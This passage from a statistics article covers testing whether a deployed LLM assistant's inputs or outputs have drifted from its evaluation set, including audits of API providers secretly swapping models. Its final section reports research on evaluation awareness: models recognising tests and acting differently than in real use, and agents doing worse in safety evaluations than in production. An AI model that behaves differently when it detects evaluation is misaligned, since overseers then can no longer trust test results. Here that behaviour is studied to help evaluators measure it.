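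1. Use the earlier pairs to choose a function g, with values between −1/2 and 1/2, that seems to separate evaluation prompts from deployment inputs. Also choose a stake λ between −1 and 1.
2. Take a new evaluation prompt X and a new deployment input Y.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × (g(X) − g(Y)).

If F = G, g(X) and g(Y) have the same expected value, so the gambler can't make money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. The company rejects F = G when the wealth reaches 20, so its false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period is at most 5%. The wealth is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when the analyst stops.

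In an earlier example, the share of refund questions rose from 10% to 15%. Let g be −1/2 for a refund question and 1/2 for any other prompt. In 13.5% of pairs only the deployment input concerns a refund, and in 8.5% only the evaluation prompt does. The best stake is about 0.23, so the wealth grows by 23% in the first case, shrinks by 23% in the second and otherwise stays the same. The logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.0057 per pair on average, so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 520 pairs. In practice the gambler has to learn both g and the stake, which takes more pairs. For prompts with many coordinates, Shekhar and Ramdas estimate MMD's witness function from the earlier pairs and use it as g, an approach that requires no permutations.

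The guarantee requires independent pairs, so the company can't keep reusing its 1,000 evaluation prompts. But a test on inputs doesn't need graded answers, so the company can draw more prompts from last spring's traffic. It should also include each customer in only one pair.

The two prompts in a pair may depend on each other, as long as swapping them would not change their joint distribution when there is no drift. The company can therefore pair a prompt from Monday morning with one from a Monday morning last spring, which removes the weekly cycle from the comparison. Shekhar and Ramdas also extend the method to distributions that change over time.

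### Finding when drift began

A sequential test can show that the inputs have drifted without showing when the drift began. Change-point methods look back over a sequence and estimate the date. Ghoshal, Banerjee and Ghosh (2025), in *On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances*, split a sequence of n observations after each possible position t and compute

S(t) = t(n − t)/n² × [(T₁₂ − T₁₁)² + (T₁₂ − T₂₂)²]

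T₁₁ is the average distance between pairs of observations before the split, T₂₂ is the average between pairs after it, and T₁₂ is the average between pairs with one observation on each side. The position with the largest S(t) is the candidate change-point, and a permutation test checks whether that value is larger than chance would produce. As in the Biswas-Ghosh test, squaring the two differences separately prevents the cancellation that weakens the energy distance.

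Ghoshal and colleagues tested the method on sequences of 50 observations, each with 200 coordinates, with a change after the 25th observation. When every mean shifted by 0.3, the new method and existing methods based on energy distance, kernels and graphs all did well. When every variance rose from 1 to 1.3, the new method nearly always found the change, while the existing methods did poorly. With Euclidean distance, the new method missed changes that left the means and the total variance the same, but with L¹ distance it detected them very well.

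A recent change is harder to detect because few observations follow it. In one set of calculations for very high dimension, 30 observations were enough to guarantee detection of a change halfway through the sequence, but a change near either end could need about 50.

The permutation test again assumes independent observations, so a run of prompts from one customer could look like a change-point. The company could instead take one prompt per user each week and average the embeddings. These weekly averages depend on each other less than consecutive prompts do, but a test on them would miss any drift that leaves the average embedding unchanged.

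## Testing model outputs instead of inputs

Comparing the support assistant's answers can show that a provider has replaced the model behind it, which comparing prompts cannot. The 94% score also came from staff grading answers. Once software turns each answer into a number or an embedding, the company can run the same two-sample tests as before without grading anything. But a difference between two samples of answers has more than one possible cause, and answers depend on each other in more ways than prompts do.

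### Changed prompts or changed behaviour

Let π(x) be the probability that prompt x arrives, and P(y | x) the probability that the model answers it with y. Then

probability of output y = sum over x of π(x) × P(y | x)

Output drift is a difference between two distributions of outputs. It can be caused by input drift, which changes the input distribution π, or by a new model or new instructions for the old one, which change P(y | x), the distribution of outputs y given an input x.

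Suppose the old version of the assistant transfers 5% of billing questions and 25% of fault reports to human staff. A new version transfers 10% of billing questions and the same share of fault reports. Billing questions have also fallen from 80% of prompts to 60%, and fault reports make up the rest.

| Share of prompts handed to staff | Last spring's prompts | This week's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9% | 13% |
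| New version | 13% | 16% |

The company's records contain only the 9% from last spring and the 16% from this week, so it has to rerun some prompts to separate the causes. The difference within a column comes from behaviour alone, and the difference within a row comes from input drift alone. The two causes can also cancel out. If the new version handed over 5% of billing questions and 15% of fault reports, this week's share would be 9%, the same as last spring, and a test on that share would detect no change even though both the prompts and the behaviour had changed.

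*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by keeping π the same in both samples. Its null hypothesis is π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) describes the version under test, so only a change in behaviour can make the hypothesis false.

### Several answers to one prompt

A language model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, and collecting many answers to a few prompts is easy. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from separate, fresh conversations may be independent draws for a given prompt, but they are not independent in the way answers from different people are.

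Suppose the company collects 50 answers to each of 100 prompts and measures one property of every answer. The prompts' average values have a variance of 1, and answers to the same prompt also vary around their average with a variance of 1. The variance of the overall mean is

1/100 + 1/5,000 = 0.0102

With 5,000 independent answers, each to a different prompt, it would be 2/5,000, or 0.0004. The 5,000 answers are therefore only as informative as 196 independent ones. Collecting more answers to the same prompts could not raise this number above 200, so the company would learn more from one answer to each of 201 prompts. If the company compares two such samples from different sets of 100 prompts and treats all the answers as independent, a nominal 5% test of the means gives a false alarm about 70% of the time.

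An equal split of the variance is realistic for some tasks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. The correlation between ratings of the same item was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, the correlation was only 0.171, but the 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts and were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The published confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

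Outputs can also be correlated when their prompts share a passage or question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation, with ordinary ones for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

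### Tokens, agent steps and conversations

It is safer to treat a whole answer as one observation than to count each token separately, because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. The ASK-NN test compares the hidden states of single tokens, and its theory assumes that these are i.i.d. Zakharov and colleagues acknowledge that strong dependence between nearby tokens violates this assumption. Their hallucination scores can still rank responses usefully, but a p-value from shuffling tokens would not be reliable.

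In agentic work, the dependence extends beyond one answer because each output becomes part of the next input, as when an assistant looks up an order, reads the result and then decides on a refund. A test should therefore treat the whole run as one observation, from the customer's request to the final result. Replaying recorded steps one at a time is less informative, because a new version that chooses a different tool at step 3 would never reach the recorded step 4. Even a small change in behaviour can affect many long runs. If an update changes the choice at each step with 1% probability, independently of the other steps, 39% of 50-step runs will contain at least one changed choice.

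Customers also react to answers. If the new version asks more clarifying questions, customers will send more short replies, and a KS test on prompt length may report input drift that the assistant caused. Restricting the test to the first message of each conversation removes most of this effect, though a customer who got a useless answer may start a new conversation the next day. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds that requests can share an incident, a cache or a route through the provider's servers. It advises recording message order, conversation boundaries and system resets so that analysts can account for these links.

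### Copied answers and silent updates

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely token, so 50 answers to one prompt may be identical. In the example, the variance within prompts would then be 0, and the 5,000 answers would be equivalent to exactly 100 independent answers.

Lowering the temperature doesn't make a score more precise, either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of true/false questions on which the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. At the normal temperature, the company can average several answers to each question to reduce the noise within questions, but this doesn't reduce the variance between questions.

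Caching can cause false alarms. Gao and colleagues note that the provider Fireworks AI disclosed using semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt is similar to an earlier one. Suppose two identical versions of the assistant each generate a random answer to a prompt, store it, and return it 50 times. If the stored answers differ, the two samples have no answer in common, and a test that counts the copies as independent will almost certainly reject. Keeping only one answer per prompt from each version prevents this.

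A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this variation to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and, as a result, the details of its arithmetic. Answers from the same busy hour share these conditions, so they are not quite independent.

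The provider may also change the model while the company is collecting answers. Gao and colleagues aimed to collect each sample within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests spread some samples over days, and in one case over three weeks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-week collection has about a 5% chance of including a change. To limit the effect of such changes, the company can query both versions in random order over the same period, record the time of every answer, and compare each version's early answers with its late ones.

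### Sending the same prompts to both versions

A paired design removes the variation between prompts.

1. Send each of the 100 prompts 50 times to the old version and 50 times to the new one, in random order and always in a fresh conversation.
2. For each prompt, compute a distance between the two sets of answers, such as the energy distance between their embeddings. Add the distances over all prompts.
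3. Shuffle the version labels among the 100 answers to each prompt, never between prompts, and compute the sum again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and calculate the p-value as in any permutation test.

If both versions behave the same on a prompt, the 100 answers to that prompt are exchangeable with each other, but not with answers to other prompts. Moving version labels between prompts would give the two versions different mixtures of prompts, which the design rules out.

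In the example with equal variances, giving both versions the same 100 prompts, instead of 100 different prompts each, reduces the standard error of the difference between their means from 0.143 to 0.02. A test with 80% power can then detect a difference of 0.056 instead of 0.40. If an analyst uses the same prompts but treats all 10,000 answers as independent, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.6%, and the power to detect a difference of 0.056 falls to 51%.

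Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful. Once the variation between prompts has cancelled out, most of the remaining noise may come from randomness in the answers. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that answer randomness was typically the larger source of noise when two models answered the same questions.

The null hypothesis is that the versions behave the same on these 100 prompts. A rejection shows that behaviour on at least one of them has changed. The test doesn't measure whether the prompts still represent what customers ask, and a failure to reject is only weak evidence about behaviour on other prompts. If an update affects 1% of the prompts customers send, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no affected prompts. If it affects 3%, the chance is 5%.

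Estimating the average change on new prompts requires treating each prompt as one observation. For each prompt, the company subtracts the old version's average from the new version's, then computes the standard error from how much these 100 differences vary. If the true change varies between prompts with a variance of 0.1, the standard error is 0.037 instead of 0.02. It is larger because it includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which the within-prompt shuffle holds fixed.

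### *Model Equality Testing*

Gao and colleagues tested whether companies that serve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, really serve the model they name. Their test uses MMD with a simple string kernel, which defines the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the number of positions where their tokens match. Answers to different prompts have a similarity of 0.

This kernel uses only the distribution of tokens at each position, so it misses changes in how the positions depend on each other, just as separate KS tests on the coordinates of an embedding miss changes in how the coordinates depend on each other. Kernels that can detect any difference between distributions did worse with small samples. One of them counts only exact matches between answers, and a few hundred long answers may contain none.

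In simulations, the test compared full-precision models with altered copies. Some copies were quantized (their weights were stored with fewer bits to save money), and others added a hidden statistical watermark to their text. The models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten continuations per passage, the test's median power was 77.4%, although it rarely detected the mildest quantization, to 16 bits. It also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning (further training) after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not.

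Many providers return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so an outside auditor has to compare characters instead. This raises the number of positions from 50 to about 1,000 and lowers the test's power. For an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, power fell from 79% to 30%, but using five times as many answers raised it to 96%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine providers of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as failing only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than $1. Some differences were as large as those between different models. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

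Their permutation procedure keeps each answer with its prompt and shuffles these pairs between the two samples, regardless of prompt. This is valid in their formal set-up because they draw a prompt at random for every answer, which makes the pairs i.i.d. If the company fixes 50 answers per prompt in advance, it has to shuffle only among answers to the same prompt.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is genuine.

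### Cheaper and more frequent tests

Later methods need fewer or shorter answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requests one answer per prompt and ranks it among many answers from a local copy of the reference model. If the provider serves that model, every rank is equally likely. Using a different prompt for each answer removes the dependence between repeated answers. The prompts also resemble ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

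Chauvin and colleagues used even less text to monitor 189 endpoints. They sent only the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities that the model gave to its most likely first tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method uses a permutation test to compare their averages in two samples. On 290 slightly altered copies of five models, its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for *Model Equality Testing*. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

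For the live endpoints, they compared each day's results with the previous day's. Instead of relying on p-values, they flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This protects against false alarms at endpoints whose results always fluctuate.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) uses near-deterministic decoding to detect changes to a model. At temperature 0, a small change usually leaves the most likely token the same, so it doesn't show in the output. But if a prompt leaves two tokens almost exactly tied for most likely, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change can break the tie, and the model then always returns the same token. The paper reports finding such prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

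Their simplest test rejects if a token appears in one sample and never in the other. With two equally likely tokens and only three new answers, all three match 25% of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so testing a single prompt would raise many false alarms. In practice, they averaged over up to five prompts and required a change to last at least four days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed by this standard. A public changelog confirmed one case, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

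Leshin and colleagues use the paired design described above. Every few hours, their system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It uses e-values to combine the p-values from successive checks. In controlled trials, the system needed only one check to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software or quantization, but it needed 18 to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Every comparison uses the same baseline until the system reports a change, so an unusual baseline can lower many p-values together, as an unusual evaluation set does in weekly input tests.

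In November 2025, the system reported a change at nearly every check of one provider's version of the model Kimi K2, and no changes in the developer's own version. Leshin and colleagues caution that requests may go to a varying mix of machines, which makes it hard to tell a sudden change from permanent instability. One alarm at another provider had a clear cause, as the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a failure.

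### Tests of a changed prompt or setting

The same approach can test whether a change in the prompt affects the answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect and embed answers to a prompt and to an altered version of it. They compare the similarities among the original answers with those between the original and the new answers. With 20 answers of each kind, this means comparing 190 similarities with 400. Each answer contributes to many of these similarities, so they are not independent observations. The test therefore shuffles the 40 answers and recomputes all the similarities each time.

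In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues added instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a healthcare question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but non-medical roles did in five of eight cases. Smaller models showed no clear pattern. Of the 72 comparisons in the full experiment, 18 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four. The experiment used a single question, so it doesn't show how these models react to roles in general. Rauba and colleagues also stress that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning with the chosen embedding.

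Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how much a result can depend on settings. He asked each question in six wordings and treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. As a check, he first compared two samples from the same model and found no difference. He then fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful.

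One of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A company that turns reasoning off therefore has to test its assistant in that setting, even if an earlier test with reasoning on found no change.

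## What a detected or undetected drift says about an evaluation

If a two-sample test rejects, the support company has good evidence that its prompts have changed since last spring, but it still doesn't know whether the assistant answers 94% of them correctly. Research on real prompts suggests that the size of a drift is a poor predictor of its effect.

### Drift and performance in WildChat

Seegmiller and Preum, whose MAUVE scores for WildChat appeared earlier, also measured how much the drift mattered to small language models. They divided 479,000 English conversations by time, by region, and by user group, based on how early a user first appeared and how many prompts that user sent per day. In each of 192 settings built from these divisions, they trained a model on prompts from one subset and had it answer prompts from another.

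The study fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each was compared with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the evaluation prompts. Both answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

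| Training and evaluation prompts differ in | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Two random samples of WildChat prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three kinds of drift were far larger than chance would produce.

A loss rate compares two models on the same prompts. It doesn't measure how far one model's accuracy falls when its inputs change, which is what the support company wants to know. An oracle could win 88% of the time by being only slightly better on nearly every prompt. If 16% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models each lose 42%, so the 44% loss rate for time is close to an even match.

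Within each kind of drift, larger differences between prompts tended to accompany larger drops in performance. MAUVE and performance both fell as the time gap between training and evaluation prompts grew. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two regions, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, compared with the usual 88%.

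The relation between the size of the drift and the loss rate does not hold across different kinds of drift. User groups differed least, but their loss rate was almost as high as that of regions. At a MAUVE score of 0.54, the loss rate was 77% for Tokyo and California but 44% for drift over time.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the design. A model trained on months 0 to 3 was compared with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, so their training data came partly from the same months. Models for different regions or user groups had no such overlap. High-volume users also tended to send many variations of one template, so an oracle for their group may have been trained on near-copies of the evaluation prompts.

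### Why a detected drift may do no harm

Let a(x) be the probability that the assistant answers prompt x correctly. If the assistant itself hasn't changed,

change in accuracy = sum over x of (G(x) − F(x)) × a(x)

A two-sample test measures only G − F. If a(x) is the same for every prompt, the sum is 0 no matter how far G is from F.

Suppose the assistant answers 58% of refund questions and 98% of all other questions correctly. With refunds at 10% of prompts, its accuracy is 94%. If their share rises to 15%, accuracy falls to 92%. A two-proportion test comparing the refund shares in samples of 1,000 prompts typically gives a p-value of about 0.0007. In the earlier KS example, where customers had begun to send shorter prompts, the p-value was smaller, at about 0.00009, but that drift doesn't change accuracy if the assistant answers short prompts as well as long ones.

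Large samples make the problem worse because they let a test detect differences too small to matter. With a million prompts per sample, the same test has a more than 99% chance of detecting a rise in refund questions from 10% to 10.2%, which lowers accuracy by 0.08 percentage points.

For many safety evaluations, a two-sample test is certain to reject. If half of an evaluation set asks for dangerous help and one deployment input in 10,000 does, a few dozen prompts are enough to detect the difference. The developers chose that difference deliberately, because a random sample of 1,000 deployment inputs would probably contain no dangerous requests. The drift doesn't affect the evaluation's estimate of how the model responds to dangerous requests, as long as those in the set resemble the real ones.

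A deliberately skewed evaluation set is poor at predicting how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) examined an OpenAI set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in production changed by at least half between models, results on this set predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations.

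### Estimating the effect of a drift

Importance weighting uses the graded evaluation set to estimate accuracy in deployment. Each evaluation prompt gets the weight

w(x) = G(x)/F(x)

and the estimate is the weighted share of correct answers. When refund questions rise from 10% to 15% of prompts, each one in the evaluation set gets a weight of 1.5, and every other prompt gets 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. The weighted accuracy is 92%, without any new grading.

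Nobody knows F and G for whole prompts, so analysts usually estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are equally large and the classifier gives prompt x a probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Analysts can therefore reuse the classifier from a classifier two-sample test to estimate the weights.

Importance weighting needs evaluation prompts of every kind that customers now send. If nobody asked about the new product last spring, F is 0 for those questions, and no weighting can recover how well the assistant answers them. Prompts that were rare in the evaluation set cause a milder problem. If refund questions rise from 1% to 30% of prompts, each of the ten refund questions in a 1,000-prompt evaluation set gets a weight of 30, and the effective sample size, (sum of w)²/(sum of w²), drops from 1,000 to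 about 105. Importance weighting therefore becomes less reliable as the classifier separates the samples better and the evidence of drift grows stronger.

It also requires covariate shift, meaning that the relation between the recorded inputs and the right answers stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fault in data processing can break this condition. Its example is a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel. In one scenario, the mix of subscribers shifts towards people who listen less and are more likely to cancel. In another, a database fault records zero activity for a random half of subscribers, whose real habits and risk don't change. Both lower the recorded activity, so a two-sample test would detect either.

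The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs new records with older, labelled ones and assumes the outcomes have not changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
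|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked very well for the change in behaviour, but it was worse than no correction for the recording fault because it treated subscribers with a false zero as if they had really stopped listening.

Leest and colleagues therefore handle the two causes separately. They first reproduce the known fault on older, labelled data, for example by deleting the same share of values. They then reweight those data to match the current population, using only columns that the fault didn't affect, and run the model on the result. When values were missing from the subscriber data, the average error in F1 was 0.068 with this method, compared with 0.099 with importance weighting and 0.112 when assuming no change. The combined method was usually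 the best across their datasets. In most of the experiments, they introduced the faults themselves and assumed that engineers had identified each one correctly.

In a twelve-week illustration with five such faults, the size of a change often had little to do with its effect on performance. In week 6, a failed lookup of customer profiles affected a large share of records, but fixing it would have improved performance only a little. In week 12, correcting out-of-date activity data would have slightly lowered the F1 score. The method also did not detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for an unknown reason.

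These methods exist because outcomes can take a long time to arrive, such as 37 days in the subscription example. The support company's staff, however, can grade an answer the day the assistant gives it. If they grade 300 answers drawn at random from this week's traffic, the margin of error for an accuracy near 94% is about 2.7 percentage points. That estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about what drifted, and it covers questions missing from the evaluation set.

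### Why a failure to detect drift does not show a match

Suppose a share e of deployment inputs is of a new type with distribution H, and the rest still follow F. Then G = (1 − e)F + eH, and for any event A,

|G(A) − F(A)| = e × |H(A) − F(A)| ≤ e

The probability of any event, such as an input being at most 100 characters long or falling in a given orthant, changes by at most e. The true KS gap and the true gap in any orthant of the Fasano-Franceschini test are therefore at most e. MMD has the same weakness, because its value between F and G is e times its value between F and H. MMD² is therefore proportional to e².

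With n inputs in each sample, the KS test rejects at the 5% level when the observed gap exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n). A true gap of e reaches this threshold when n is about 3.7/e². With fewer inputs, the test can reject only if sampling noise makes the observed gap larger than the true one.

| Share of new inputs | Inputs per sample for a KS gap of this size to reach the threshold | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
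|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,480 | 59 |
| 1% | 37,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 2,995 |

The middle column shows the best case, in which every new input is longer than all the old ones. If the KS gap between new and old input lengths is only 0.3, the required number is 11 times as large. The support company can't reach most of these figures, because with 1,000 evaluation prompts the threshold never falls below 0.043.

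Someone who reads 300 random deployment inputs will probably see at least one example of a type that makes up 1% of deployment inputs, but they must also recognise it as new. Knowing what to look for helps a statistical test just as much. If a feature identifies the new type, six cases in one sample and none in an equally large one give a p-value of about 0.03. A sample of 600 contains six cases on average when the type's share is 1%, so a test on that feature needs far fewer than 37,000 inputs. A general test is much less sensitive, and dimensionality reduction may remove the difference before the test begins.

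If 1% of deployment inputs are new questions that the test missed, the assistant's average accuracy falls only from 94% to about 93%, even if it gets all of them wrong. Rare inputs matter more when a single bad answer is serious, for instance if an unusual wording makes the assistant reveal another customer's address. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure in one conversation out of 10 million would probably not appear in a simulation of a million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once is under 10%, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations.

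### Equivalence tests

An ordinary test has the null hypothesis F = G, while an equivalence test has the null hypothesis that the two distributions differ by at least a stated margin. Rejecting the equivalence test's null hypothesis supports the claim that they differ by less than that margin. A small sample therefore makes the company less likely to conclude that the evaluation set matches the deployment inputs, whereas with an ordinary test it makes the company more likely to find no drift.

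The standard way to show that the share of refund questions has changed by less than a chosen margin is to run two one-sided tests. One tests the null hypothesis that the share rose by at least the margin, and the other tests the null hypothesis that it fell by at least the margin. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference in shares lies entirely within the margin.

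Suppose refund questions make up 10% of the 1,000 evaluation prompts and 11% of 1,000 deployment inputs, and the company has chosen a margin of 3 percentage points. The 90% interval for the difference, −1.3 to 3.3 points, contains 0, so there is no clear evidence of drift. But it also extends past 3, so the company can't claim a match. With a million prompts per sample, a difference of 0.2 points would be clear evidence of drift, yet still clearly within the margin.

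Showing a match takes more data than many evaluation sets contain. If the true shares are both 10%, the test with a 3-point margin has 80% power with about 1,700 prompts per sample and about 45% power with 1,000. A 1-point margin requires about 15,000 prompts per sample for 80% power.

The same idea works for the whole distribution of prompt lengths. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality implies that each sample's empirical distribution function stays within √(ln(80)/(2n)) of the true one, or 0.047 for n = 1,000, with at least 97.5% probability. With at least 95% confidence, the true KS gap is therefore no more than 0.094 above the observed one. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution have an observed gap of about 0.04 on average, so the company could usually claim only that the true gap is below about 0.13. Showing that it is below 0.10 would take roughly 1,800 prompts per sample,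 and showing that it is below 0.01 would take about 175,000. The inequality is conservative, so a sharper method could need somewhat fewer.

No test can rule out every fine-grained difference between two sets of 768-coordinate embeddings with realistic sample sizes, so the company has to choose which quantities must match and how closely. Accuracy is the most natural choice. To show that accuracy has fallen by less than 3 points, the staff can run a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that it has fallen by 3 points or more. If accuracy is still 94% and they have 1,000 graded evaluation answers, grading about 630 deployment answers would give them an 80% chance of rejecting that hypothesis.

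They should set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise they can always find one that is just wide enough.

### Models that recognise evaluations

We have assumed so far that the assistant's behaviour on a given prompt does not depend on where the prompt came from. But language models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that does this acts as a classifier two-sample test between evaluation transcripts and deployment transcripts. The drift it detects may consist of details that evaluators thought harmless, such as neat formatting. Those details affect the score if the model behaves differently when it detects them.

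In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine models in that study reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. The AUC measures how reliably a model ranks evaluation transcripts above deployment transcripts.

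Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 newer transcripts and twelve models. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured performance, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

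An AUC also gives a minimum difference between the two distributions. If no event's probability differs by more than v between the two distributions, the AUC of any classifier is at most 1 − (1 − v)²/2. An AUC of 0.89 therefore means that some property of the transcripts is at least 53 percentage points more common in one collection than in the other.

Any two-sample test may detect a difference that has little to do with the question of interest. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for deployment transcripts depended on which model had written them, because every judge rated one Claude model's transcripts the most lifelike. Agentic sessions also made up 44% of the deployment transcripts but only 24% of the evaluation transcripts, a difference that a model could use to tell the two sets apart. The deployment transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble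 a company's private traffic.

Williams and colleagues had access to such traffic. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. At those rates, four transcripts of each kind would often be enough for a two-sample test to detect the difference. The model would label all eight correctly about three-quarters of the time, which would give a p-value of 1/70. The model's reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

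#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Developers therefore also count how often a model mentions being tested. In Williams and colleagues' alignment evaluations, which look for harmful or deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

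Recent evidence on the effect is mixed. Anthropic reports in its system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators used interpretability tools to look for test awareness inside the model and connected it to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

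*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) explains that a model may behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and its actions harmless, and better if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. An evaluation overstates the risk in the first case and understates it in the second.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents in safety evaluations with the same agents facing similar decisions in production, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, while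 a wrong objective lowered it.

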